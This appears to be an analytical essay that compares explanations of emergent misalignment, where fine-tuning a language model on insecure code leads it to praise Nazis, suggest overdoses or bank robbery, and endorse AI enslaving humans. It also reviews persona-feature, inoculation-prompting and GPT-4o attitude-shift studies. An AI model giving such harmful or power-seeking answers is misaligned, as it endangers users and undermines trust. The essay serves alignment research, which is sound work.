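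Research on humans favours the narrow outcome. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) review how one moral act affects the next in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. They take self-perception theory to predict consistency only when the two acts belong to the same domain. Someone who recycles may decide they are an environmentalist and make other green choices, but this shouldn't affect whether they steal. By the same reasoning, writing insecure code should affect other code but not the model's views on whether AI should enslave humans.

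The best defense of the self-perception explanation is that the relevant domain is harming the person who asked for help, which covers suggesting an overdose to a bored user as much as writing insecure code. That may be right, but praising Nazis harms the user only in a stretched sense, and someone who chooses the domain after seeing the results can make almost any result look consistent with the theory.

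Evans has a more specific account of why the change was broad. The training task only requires the assistant to be malicious when writing code, but every example also fits an assistant that is malicious in general. No example rewards it for behaving well elsewhere, so the change spreads beyond code. This argument is about the incentives in the training data, and Bem's theory has no equivalent.

The difference between narrow and broad change is also a matter of degree. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer the question, the more evil the answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o's results also drop, from over 80% insecure code on coding tasks to 6% misaligned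 answers on the larger question set. These rates measure different things, but someone who had predicted a mostly narrow change could still cite them as some support.

### Better behaviour to make up for the bad code

The strangest outcome would have been for the model to become more careful elsewhere after thousands of insecure replies, for example by adding warnings to medical advice or stating uncertainty unprompted. People are said to do this. Psychologists call it moral cleansing or moral compensation when a bad act leads to a good one, and moral licensing when the reverse happens. Moral consistency is when an act leads to more of the same kind.

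Self-perception theory predicts that a person who does something bad and infers that they have a bad character will continue behaving badly. For the inference alone to improve behavior, one would have to hold the implausible belief that malicious authors are less likely than benign ones to supply insecure code that nobody asked for.

The derivation needs a second principle, such as that people want to think of themselves as moral and do good deeds to restore that view when it is damaged. *Why Does the "Sinner" Act Prosocially?* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2016) proposes guilt as the link, with an effect that depends on how much being moral matters to the person's identity. *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that making people feel guilty increases helpful behaviour by a small amount, mostly towards the person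 they had wronged. But guilt is a kind of discomfort, and Bem's theory was attractive largely because it could explain attitude change without it. A defender who added guilt would therefore be using something much closer to Festinger's theory.

Such a defender could at least have cited studies. Ferguson and colleagues describe one from 1969 in which people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign. Ferguson and colleagues also combined 132 results, from 14,443 participants, on what people do after a bad act. On average, people compensated, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) of 0.23. The effect was 0.27 when experimenters measured good deeds, such as donating to charity, and −0.02 when they measured bad ones, such as cheating.

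The paper found no reliable tendency for bad acts to lead to more bad acts under any conditions. This was true even when the two acts were in the same domain, or when people had actually done the bad thing instead of remembering or imagining it, although the paper had expected from self-perception theory that both would make the tendency more likely.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the theory to explain emergent misalignment, because their explanation needs one bad act to lead to more. The comparison is loose, though, because a participant typically does one bad thing in a laboratory, after a lifetime of forming a view of themselves, and nobody has made a participant do 6,000 bad things in a row. The compensation effect also may not be real. Two standard corrections for unpublished studies reduced the average effect from 0.23 to −0.08 and 0.10, neither clearly different from zero,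 although Ferguson and colleagues think these corrections may be too strong.

The evidence on good acts is also mixed. People who agree to a small request for help are more likely to agree to a larger one later, with an effect of about 0.44. This is the result psychologists most often explain by self-perception. But Ferguson and colleagues found reliable consistency only in studies of this design. Once they controlled for other features of the studies, the domain of the act and whether people had really performed it again made no difference.

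The evidence for moral licensing has held up less well. In 2015 Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott corrected the earlier estimates for missing studies in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* and got −0.05 by one method and 0.18 by another. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, with samples of 105 to 940 people, did not confirm an earlier finding that people give less to charity after writing about their own good traits. A large multi-site replication of the best-known licensing experiment found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

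Differences in whether participants were observed may explain some of the failures. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, puts the licensing effect at 0.65 when someone observes the participants and 0.13 when nobody does. Correcting for publication bias lowers these figures to 0.51 and about zero. If that holds up, licensing is mostly about managing one's reputation and has little to do with how people see themselves in private.

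The secure-code control makes it hard to believe that licensing explains the actual finding. A defender could say that the model's long record of good behaviour in safety training gave it permission to misbehave. But the control's 6,000 replies were all modest good deeds, and the model behaved no worse after training on them.

### What the observed result is worth

Self-perception theory could therefore have explained an unchanged character, or a merely sloppy one, with its existing ideas. It is very flexible, but it does rule out an improvement unless a motive is added from outside the theory.

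Suppose a defender had to bet before the experiment, and put 0.6 on broad misalignment, 0.2 on worse code and nothing else, 0.17 on no change of character and 0.03 on an improvement. These numbers are invented, but they are kind to the theory. Suppose too that a rival account, with no view about self-perception, gave broad misalignment 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then

0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

and someone who started at even odds between the two accounts should move to about 0.55 in favour of self-perception theory. It would take 17 independent results of this quality to bring them to 0.95.

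Even 0.6 may be too high. Betley and colleagues write that their findings surprised researchers in the field, and the psychologists' rule about domains suggests a narrow change. If an honest defender of the theory would have given broad misalignment a probability of only 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the finding counts slightly against the theory.

### Whether the educational control was a risk

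The contrast between the insecure and educational datasets is weaker evidence for self-perception theory than it looks. It is what Kelley's discounting principle would suggest, and the educational models could have turned out as misaligned as the others. But people applied the theory to emergent misalignment only after the paper that announced the finding had reported the control, so the control did not test a prediction made from the theory. By the researchers' own account, even the hypothesis about perceived intent came out of the control.

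The theory still deserves some credit. Kelley didn't devise discounting to explain language models, yet a psychologist who knew only that insecure code causes broad misalignment could have used it to predict that an innocent request would reduce the effect. This prediction could not have come from an account on which only the content of the code matters, because the code is the same in both datasets. But the result doesn't favor the theory over the referee's suggestion that benign cues simply override the effect.

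The prediction also works only if the circumstances are limited to the conversation, because the training process would otherwise excuse the insecure code in both datasets. Anyone who applied the theory after February 2025 knew to exclude training. Having excluded it, they can't use it later to excuse the behaviour whenever a model fails to become misaligned.

A later experiment did not find this contrast. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on both datasets and judged 400 answers from each fine-tuned model. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational models 4.5% to 8.0%, so the educational excuse, if anything, increased misalignment.

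A trace of the expected difference appeared at the start of training. In 69% of the 75 groups of test prompts, the first update on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than the first update on educational code did. But the gap was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared, and it didn't show up in the models' answers after 375 steps of training.

A defender of self-perception theory could reasonably reply that a model of this size is too weak to make much use of the user's reasons, or that the rates are too low to compare. But nobody applying the theory had said beforehand how capable a model has to be before an excuse should have an effect.

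## Rival explanations and the predictions they share

At least three other explanations of emergent misalignment also fit the educational control, and none requires the model to infer anything about itself. On the persona account, fine-tuning strengthens a bad character the model can already imitate. On the easier-solution account, being bad in general is simpler to learn than being bad only when writing code. On the optimisation-pressure account, a training example changes the model's behaviour in other contexts less when the example was already likely in its own context.

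### The persona account

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for a character inside the model. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, and every dataset caused broad misalignment. For example, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

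They then looked for what had changed inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Next they "steered" the model with each one, adding the feature to its internal activity while it answered. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

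The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal or a villain in fan fiction. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. This removed almost all of the misalignment in the insecure-code model, but less of it in a model trained on bad legal advice.

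OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning that rewards insecure code strengthens a toxic character, because that makes such code more probable, and it strengthens the character's other habits too. The paper suggests asking, "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on".

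Steering experiments are good evidence because they change the feature directly and then measure behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models, with misalignment rates of up to 62%, and traces the features to web pages about villains and domination. But the toxic persona is only a partial explanation, since several of the other nine features concern sarcasm and no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model.

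Li and colleagues argue more strongly against a general evil persona. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models simply prompted to be evil. The fine-tuned models' answers again tended to be less evil at greater distances from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. The prompted models showed almost no such relationship, averaging −0.08. They also took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the internal direction they had linked to misalignment in its insecure-code counterpart. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, though they should have fallen if the two models shared an evil persona.

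This counts against one all-purpose villain, but Anthropic's version of the account doesn't need one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in its story. *The Persona Selection Model* describes training as an update to a whole distribution of possible Assistants. When the training data pair a prompt x with a reply y, characters who would have given that reply gain weight:

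P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

After training there is still a distribution over characters, so different questions can draw out different ones. That makes the model compatible with Li and colleagues' results but also harder to refute. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the model doesn't predict how coherent the resulting persona will be.

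### The easier-solution account

Evans observed that the insecure-code data are equally consistent with an assistant that is malicious in general and one that is malicious only in code, but this doesn't explain why training would produce the general version. In a 2026 paper that Li and colleagues summarize, Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

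A solution could be easier because it is more efficient, fitting the training data with a smaller change to the model's weights, or because it is more stable, still fitting the data after small disturbances to those weights. A narrowly misaligned model has to write bad code and also detect when to behave normally. If the model already has an internal feature that controls harmfulness, activating it everywhere may require a smaller change than activating it only for code.

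The change can be small. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training rank-1 LoRA adapters on nine layers of a model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is their shorter dimension. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, which holds 25 million numbers, a rank-2 adapter trains 20,000 numbers and a rank-512 adapter trains about 5 million.

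Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, used adapter rank to test a related idea. A low-rank adapter may lack the capacity to learn a new skill for writing insecure code, so it has to amplify a character who would write it, which Cundy calls "method-acting". Misalignment should therefore peak at intermediate ranks, because a high-rank adapter can learn the skill itself and a very low-rank one can't learn much of anything.

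Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model three times at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. The fit to the insecure code improved steadily with rank, while misalignment peaked at around rank 50 and then fell, as predicted. This is a nice result because the prediction is unusual and the other accounts don't obviously make it. But the result is fragile, because only about 2% of answers were misaligned and two questions produced most of the effect. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, where it should have disappeared if limited capacity were the only cause. Cundy also stored numbers less precisely above rank 192 to save memory, so rank wasn't the only thing that changed.

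*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a different search for a narrow solution, using 29 learning schedules on one model and one kind of data. No run fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is expected if narrow solutions are hard to reach, but changing the learning schedule is only one way to look for them.

The easier-solution account doesn't by itself explain why harmfulness should be the easier solution. Personas may be the reason, since Marks and colleagues argue that reusing characters the model already knows is a simple way to fit new training data. So both accounts may be true, with the persona account describing what fine-tuning strengthens and the easier-solution account explaining why it strengthens that instead of something narrower.

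The account can also explain the educational control. There the user asks for insecure code, so a chat model can fit every example by doing what the user asks, as it already does. The account predicts much less about how the model describes itself, or about whether it matters who wrote the replies or whether the model could have refused.

### The optimisation-pressure account

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this account in *Inoculation Prompting* to explain why a prompt that asks for bad behaviour during training can reduce that behaviour later. They suggest that the prompt makes the training examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. They think the requests in the educational data work the same way.

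Surprise here means the penalty that fine-tuning gives a model for a training reply, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that reply. In the earlier calculation with a malicious and a benign author, unrequested insecure code had an overall probability of 0.0149, for a penalty of 4.2. Requested insecure code had a probability of 0.95, for a penalty of 0.05. A model has almost nothing left to learn from a reply it already gives a probability near 1.

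Wichers and colleagues sketch a similar model in their own *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title. They assume that training brings a trait to a level that depends on what the training rewards, not on the prompt. Suppose that level is 0.9. Training must raise the trait by 0.9 if the untrained model shows none of it, but by only 0.05 if a prompt already brings it to 0.85. So the better a prompt draws out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it should remain afterwards.

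Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call this process explaining away and describe it in terms similar to Kelley's. They treat the training signal as a sum of terms, one for each trait it rewards. A prompt that asks for a trait supplies that trait's term in advance, so the model can attribute the trait to "the temporary context" and learn only what is left over.

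But their experiments also suggest that no excuse is necessary. They taught Llama-3.1-8B traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence by planting them in 5% of its training prompts. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a trait during training reduced how much of that trait the model learned, much as a prompt did. This steering makes the reply more probable without adding any reason for it to the conversation. If the same thing happened with insecure code, it would be hard to explain by discounting, because an observer reading the conversation would find no outside reason for the reply.

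The account's weakness is that it addresses how much a model changes but not in which direction. A rude reply and a reply in Latin could be equally surprising, so −ln p can't be used to predict which one would make the model praise Nazis.

### The arithmetic they share

The persona selection model uses the same Bayesian calculation that produced discounting earlier, with characters in place of authors. Marks and colleagues explain the effect of an innocent request this way: code the user asked for is evidence of instruction-following rather than malice. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

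Optimisation pressure fits into the same calculation. Imagine a model whose predictions are a weighted mix of what the two authors would write, and suppose that training can change only the weights. The slope that training follows, which is the change in the log-probability of a reply for a small change in the log-odds of malice, is then

P(malicious | reply) − P(malicious)

For the first unrequested insecure reply, this is 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33. For a requested one, it is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. At least in this toy model, a training step moves the weights in the direction of the Bayesian inference, and does not change them when the request accounts for the insecure code.

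The educational control supports the persona account and self-perception theory about equally, and gives little reason to prefer either to optimisation pressure. Nadaf did not find the contrast in a smaller model, which counts against all three explanations.

The table compares what each account implies for broad misalignment. Most entries are inferences from the accounts, because their supporters have addressed only some of these cases.

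| What varies in training | Persona | Easier solution | Optimisation pressure | Self-perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is free to refuse | More misalignment, because the bad reply reveals more about the character | Open | More, if freedom makes the bad reply less expected | More |
| The user gives an innocent reason | Less | Less, if obeying the user is the easier solution | Less, as with any prompt that makes the reply expected | Less |
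| The replies show malicious intent | More | Open | Open | More |
| The model wrote the replies itself | No difference | Open | Less, because its own words surprise it less | More |
| Self-ascription | Changes along with the character | Open | Open | Changes first and causes the rest |

The persona and self-perception columns list the same predictions for choice, justification and intent. An experiment that varies only these factors can count against the easier-solution or optimisation-pressure account, but it can't show that the model is perceiving itself.

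Optimisation pressure and the two inferential accounts make different predictions when a reply is surprising but uninformative about its author. If both authors would write some odd reply with probability 0.02, the penalty is 3.9, nearly as large as for the unrequested insecure code. But the probability of malice stays at 0.01, because both authors are equally likely to write the reply.

The accounts also seem to make different predictions about a training prompt that calls the assistant evil. Such a prompt makes bad code likely but hardly excuses it, so optimisation pressure predicts less emergent misalignment and discounting seems not to. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt does reduce it. A defender of discounting could answer that the prompt asks the assistant to play a villain, and that playing a villain on request reveals nothing about the actor. Tan and colleagues, who proposed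 optimisation pressure, also use the language of attribution when they suggest that the prompt explains away the malign intent.

### Would no misalignment have counted in favour?

Like self-perception theory, the persona account has been criticized as too flexible. In a comment on *The Persona Selection Model* on the forum LessWrong, a critic wrote that supporters could have told "an equally plausible story" if emergent misalignment had not existed. In that story, secure code is hard to write and most people who write insecure code mean well, so a model that imitates them should stay well-behaved outside code.

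A defender, writing as one of the post's authors, replied that the training examples don't look like honest mistakes. The critic disagreed, because many developers write insecure code every day, but found it harder to excuse code that gives everyone full access to a file. The critic added that people sometimes write even that to make error messages go away. The defender then estimated that about a sixth of the training examples grant this access without being asked.

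The defender's more useful point is that a result can fail to refute a theory without supporting it. The defender would not have treated an absence of emergent misalignment as strong evidence against the persona selection model, but thought it would be "insane" to treat it as evidence for the model.

A theory can survive a result and still become less probable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the persona selection model gives broad misalignment a probability of 0.6 and a rival gives it 0.3. If the misalignment doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57, and someone who started at even odds would now give the persona selection model a probability of about 0.36. Whenever a result favours one theory over another, its absence must favour the other at least a little, so a theory can't gain support over its rival from both outcomes.

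The critic next objected that careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even after seeing insecure code we should think the author is probably not malicious. In the earlier calculation with a careless author, one insecure reply left the probability of malice at only about 0.08, as the critic would expect, but that was eight times its starting value. The defender pointed out that the experiment compares the fine-tuned model with the original, so what matters is whether the probability of malice rises, not whether malice becomes likely. I think the defender is right.

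The critic's demand for a prediction made in advance is harder to answer. The arithmetic prevents a theory from gaining support whatever the result only if its supporters fix the 0.6 beforehand, and nobody in the exchange points to a case where they did. The defender recalls that emergent misalignment led many observers, including the defender, to think more in terms of personas. This suggests that they weren't looking for evidence to fit a favourite theory, but also that they hadn't predicted the result.

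The defender's better example was a model trained to use archaic bird names, which then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century and gave the number of US states as 38. The critic admitted that the opposite result would have been harder to present as a success. The example also favours the persona account over self-perception theory as a general explanation of why training on one behaviour changes others. A writer who uses old bird names may well be from the 19th century, so the persona account fits the result. Self-perception theory fits it less well, because people don't conclude that they live in the 19th century when they notice themselves using old bird names.

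### What only self-perception theory claims

Self-perception theory makes three claims that the rival explanations don't: the model draws an inference about itself, the inference depends on the behaviour being the model's own, and it comes before the broader change and causes it.

The first is the hardest to pin down, because it is unclear whether the Assistant counts as the model's self or only as a character. Evans reported that after training on insecure code, 58.2% of answers were misaligned when the chat format labelled the speaker "Assistant" and 5.6% when the label was "User_2". Either account would predict this difference, because "Assistant" is both the character's name and the closest thing the model has to a name for itself.

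The explanations differ more clearly on whether it matters who wrote the insecure code. On the persona account, any evidence about the Assistant should affect the model, whether or not that evidence is behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Bem's theory covers only what people infer from their own conduct. It should therefore predict a larger change when the model itself wrote the insecure code than when something else wrote equally bad code for the same role. The persona account predicts no difference, and optimisation pressure predicts a smaller change when the model wrote the code itself.

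One of Wang and colleagues' results fits an early inference but doesn't establish the order of events. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared only when the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. These results compare models trained on different mixtures, not successive moments in one model's training. The feature also responds to unpleasant characters in general, and it may simply be more sensitive than the test questions.

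According to self-perception theory, the model's new self-description produces its new behaviour. Finding that the self-description changed first would not be enough to show this, since a strengthened character might also show up in some answers earlier than in others. If the theory is right, preventing the model from coming to see itself as harmful should limit the misalignment, even when it trains on the same insecure code.

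## Perceived choice: GPT-4o and the essays on Putin

Self-perception theory predicts that an act should change a model more if the model was free to refuse than if it was ordered to act. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports a closely related experiment that involved no fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote essays for or against the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then rated him. Some requests let the model choose a side and others did not.

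### Why both theories predict an effect of choice

In Bem's theory, an order works like the $20 payment because it is enough to explain why someone wrote the essay. Someone who could have refused lacks such an explanation, like the students who got $1, and may conclude that they partly believe what they wrote.

Dissonance theory makes the same prediction for a different reason, which Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. People who think they chose to write an essay that clashes with their opinion can't blame the instruction for the clash, as people with little choice can, so they are more likely to change the opinion.

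An effect of choice in GPT-4o therefore doesn't support dissonance over self-perception, or the reverse. Lehr and colleagues list Bem's self-perception theory among several that would fit. In the title of their January 2025 preprint, they called the pattern "cognitive consistency", which covers both theories. They changed this to "cognitive dissonance" in the published title, although the design supports dissonance no more than self-perception.

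### The essays and the ratings

Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations in the ChatGPT web interface in October 2024. Each began with a request for an essay of about 600 words, supposedly as material for a future experiment. GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favor of Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. The prompts for the essays on Putin included the sentence "You can freely choose which type of essay to write", but also a statement that the researchers already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. Experiments on people often use this kind of nudge.

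The researchers then told GPT-4o that it would do an unrelated task, and asked it to disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated him on four seven-point scales: how good a leader he is, how good he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary he is. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could affect another. They combined the ratings into a single score, measured in standard deviations from the average.

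The score averaged 1.04 after an essay for Putin, 0.00 after a control essay and −1.03 after an essay against him. But every prompt in Study 1 offered a choice, so the study couldn't show whether choice mattered.

Study 2 had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half used the earlier prompts. In the other half, the prompt told GPT-4o that it "must" write for a particular side and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

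| Essay | Average score, no choice | Average score, choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Choice widened the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of Putin after positive and negative essays by 0.56, or about a third. Relative to the control essays, the effect was roughly equal in each direction, 0.29 for Putin and 0.27 against. Comparing the choice and no-choice groups directly gives a larger effect for the positive essays (a Cohen's d, or difference in standard deviations, of 0.98) than for the negative ones (0.25), because GPT-4o rated Putin slightly higher in the choice condition whatever it had written about.

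But three quarters of the gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual in studies of people, and that something other than choice probably produced much of the shift.

They also call the effects "enormous" by the standards of human experiments, but that comparison is misleading. Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the spread within them, and repeated runs of one model vary less than different people do. In one of their pilot studies, the runs were so alike that d reached 18.8. The shifts are still large in points on the seven-point scale, which are easier to interpret. In the choice condition, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, and his effect on Russia two points higher, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*

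### Whether the chosen essays were more persuasive

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and the better arguments might have moved its ratings further. To check, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays from Study 2. Claude rated how favourable each essay was, how highly its author seemed to think of Putin's leadership, how clear the writing was, and how satisfying the argument would be to someone who already agreed.

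In the choice condition, both the positive and the negative essays were slightly more favorable to Putin. That could help explain the higher ratings after positive essays, but it would predict higher, not lower, ratings after negative ones. When the researchers controlled for all four measures, the extra gap due to choice shrank only from 0.563 to 0.528 and remained highly significant.

This makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, but the check did not measure persuasiveness directly. The researchers had planned to ask Claude how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to rate praise of Putin as persuasive, so they used the question about satisfying readers who already agreed instead. Claude also gave nearly every essay close to the top mark for clarity, which left little variation to control for.

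### The pilot studies

Lehr and colleagues write that they expected choice to make no difference. They held that view when the project began, but by the time they registered Study 2, they had run pilots and felt "relatively certain" of finding the effect. The paper's supplement reports 12 pilots with mixed results.

The first two showed an effect of choice, mostly after negative essays. The third was unclear, and the fourth, on the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, found no significant effect. The researchers suspected that an unannounced update to GPT-4o had weakened the pattern. They then added a step asking GPT-4o to agree that it had, or had not, freely chosen its essay. With this step, four of five small pilots showed an effect, including one on Xi and one on the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. The Harvard Gazette describes the work on Xi and El-Sisi as replications that confirmed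 the result, but this overstates the evidence from pilots with 20 or fewer conversations per group.

The last pilot is the most informative about the effect of choice. The researchers ran it through OpenAI's API, the interface for programmers, and added a no-choice prompt telling GPT-4o that it had been assigned a side at random, which removed the choice without the researcher insisting on anything. Choice widened the gap by 0.91 compared with the usual command and by 0.52 compared with random assignment. The commanding wording may therefore account for part of the effect, but probably not all of it. With about 20 conversations per group, the two figures are not clearly different.

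In half of the branches in this pilot, the researchers again asked GPT-4o whether it had chosen freely. Through the API, it often replied that it had no choice, even in the choice condition. If the effect depended on GPT-4o representing itself as free, these denials should have reduced it. Lehr and colleagues therefore treat the data as less meaningful. But the effect was no smaller when the question was asked. In the choice condition, the difference between positive and negative essays was d = 4.17 with the question and 4.16 without it. After an order, it was 2.86 with the question and 3.00 without it.

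The sample is small, and these averages mix conversations in which GPT-4o denied having a choice with others in which it didn't. Still, the result suggests that the wording of the original request mattered more than anything GPT-4o later wrote about its own freedom, and a theory about self-perception doesn't easily explain that.

### The critics and the other readings

A simpler explanation of the shift is that the essay was still in the model's input when GPT-4o rated Putin. A language model produces each word from the text before it, so 600 words of praise make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, after the stretch of text a model can use at one time. They accept that it may explain the shift in the no-choice condition, but argue that it can't explain why choice made the shift bigger.

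Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) dispute this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated Study 1 three times, once in the chat interface, once through the API, and once with the whole exchange pasted into a single message. In each version, GPT-4o wrote some of the essays and the user supplied others. The ratings moved towards the essay in every condition, including those where the user supplied it.

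This is good evidence that a model's ratings can shift without it having done anything. It doesn't rule out an effect of authorship, because the ratings could shift in both conditions but shift more in one. Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay but not whether the prompt offered a choice, so their experiments don't test the main result of Study 2.

They object to that result by argument rather than experiment. They point out that everything a model produces depends on its context window, so the context window can't be a rival explanation. They add that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can change a model's answers a great deal, and they see no evidence that the choice wording is any different. Their first point is correct but doesn't identify which feature of the context matters. The second is stronger, because the choice and no-choice prompts differ in several ways. The no-choice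 prompt is more insistent and requests only one side, while the choice prompt mentions both sides and includes an explanation of what the researchers need.

On the other hand, choice pushed ratings up after positive essays and down after negative ones in Study 2, and there is no particular reason to expect an arbitrary quirk of wording to do that. The shift was also smaller in the no-choice condition. It would have been larger there if GPT-4o were trying to match the strong views that an insistent user might seem to hold.

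In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They had written that it mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

Mimicry is a third possible explanation. GPT-4o's training text very probably included many accounts of dissonance experiments, which typically use the phrase "freely choose". A model that had learned from these accounts how participants behave could reproduce the pattern without making any inference about itself.

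A fourth explanation is that GPT-4o acts like one of Bem's outside observers. When it continues a conversation, it may be inferring what the essay's writer would think of Putin, and it could do that equally well for a character called "Assistant". So even if GPT-4o is making exactly the inference Bem described, the essays can't show that it is making that inference about itself.

These explanations also make it hard to know what to expect from other models. In *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), Kundu and Goswami tested several proprietary and open models for cognitive dissonance and report that the models contradicted themselves, which is different from shifting an attitude more after a free choice. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Lehr and colleagues had trouble getting a stable result even from successive versions of it.

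### The effect of choice in people

A replication by Vaidis and colleagues failed to find the effect of choice, which psychologists have treated as well established since the 1960s. The team based its study on Croyle and Cooper's alcohol-ban experiment, in which the effect was implausibly large (d = 2.40). The replication involved 39 laboratories in 19 countries and 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained in the main analysis.

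In nearly every laboratory, the students wrote arguments for higher tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. In the high-choice group, an experimenter reminded them that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to begin. A third group also had a free choice, but wrote on the neutral topic of which other policies the university should look into.

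Students in the high-choice group felt freer to decline, averaging 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 in the low-choice group (d = 0.77). But the two groups' attitudes to higher fees were almost identical, at 2.60 and 2.66 on another nine-point scale. The estimated effect of choice on attitudes was d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. In earlier meta-analyses, the typical effect in such experiments was 0.51 or 0.81.

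Students who freely argued for higher fees did end up significantly more favourable to them than students who wrote on the neutral topic. So the students, like GPT-4o, shifted towards the position they had argued for, but they did not show the effect of choice that Lehr and colleagues considered the most humanlike part of GPT-4o's behaviour.

Defenders of either theory could say that the low-choice students still felt fairly free, since 4.44 is near the middle of the scale. They may be right, but the study varied choice in the field's standard way and produced a large difference in how free people felt. A defender of Bem could add that students already know they don't want to pay more, so their inner cues were too strong for them to infer their attitude from the essay. This defence is less convincing, because the essay still had an effect despite those cues.

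### What this does to choice as a test

If choice has little effect on people, finding an effect in a model is poor evidence that the model shares a human psychological process. It may even be evidence of mimicry, because a clear effect like GPT-4o's is what a model should show if it had learned from psychology textbooks rather than from how people actually behave. The comparison is only suggestive, because fees and Putin are very different topics.

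The replication is weaker evidence against the idea that a model treats behaviour as evidence about whoever produced it. An essay written under orders says less about its writer's beliefs, whether or not people take the orders into account. The persona account needs only that inference to be sound, so it can still predict an effect of choice in models. Self-perception theory needs this too, but it was appealing because it claimed that people actually reason about themselves this way.

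It is also unclear what counts as a choice. GPT-4o was told it could pick either side, but by Claude's ratings the essays almost always took the side the researchers had asked for. An observer who knew this would learn very little about the author's view of Putin from the essay. Suppose an admirer of Putin would write the requested positive essay with probability 0.98 and a critic would do so with probability 0.95. An observer who started from even odds would then raise the probability that the author is an admirer only to 0.51. If the observer took the offer of a choice at face value and thought a critic would write the positive essay with probability only 0.20, the probability would rise to 0.83.

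The human experiments depend on the same illusion, since nearly everyone in the high-choice group complies. In both cases, what matters is how free the writer appears to be. For a language model, that could mean at least three things: the prompt describes the assistant as free, the model has a real chance of producing a different reply, or the model describes itself as free afterwards. In the Putin studies, the prompt offered a choice, the model hardly ever departed from the request, and in the API pilot it often denied having chosen. Anyone who predicts an effect of choice should specify beforehand which of these should produce it.

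### From one conversation to the weights

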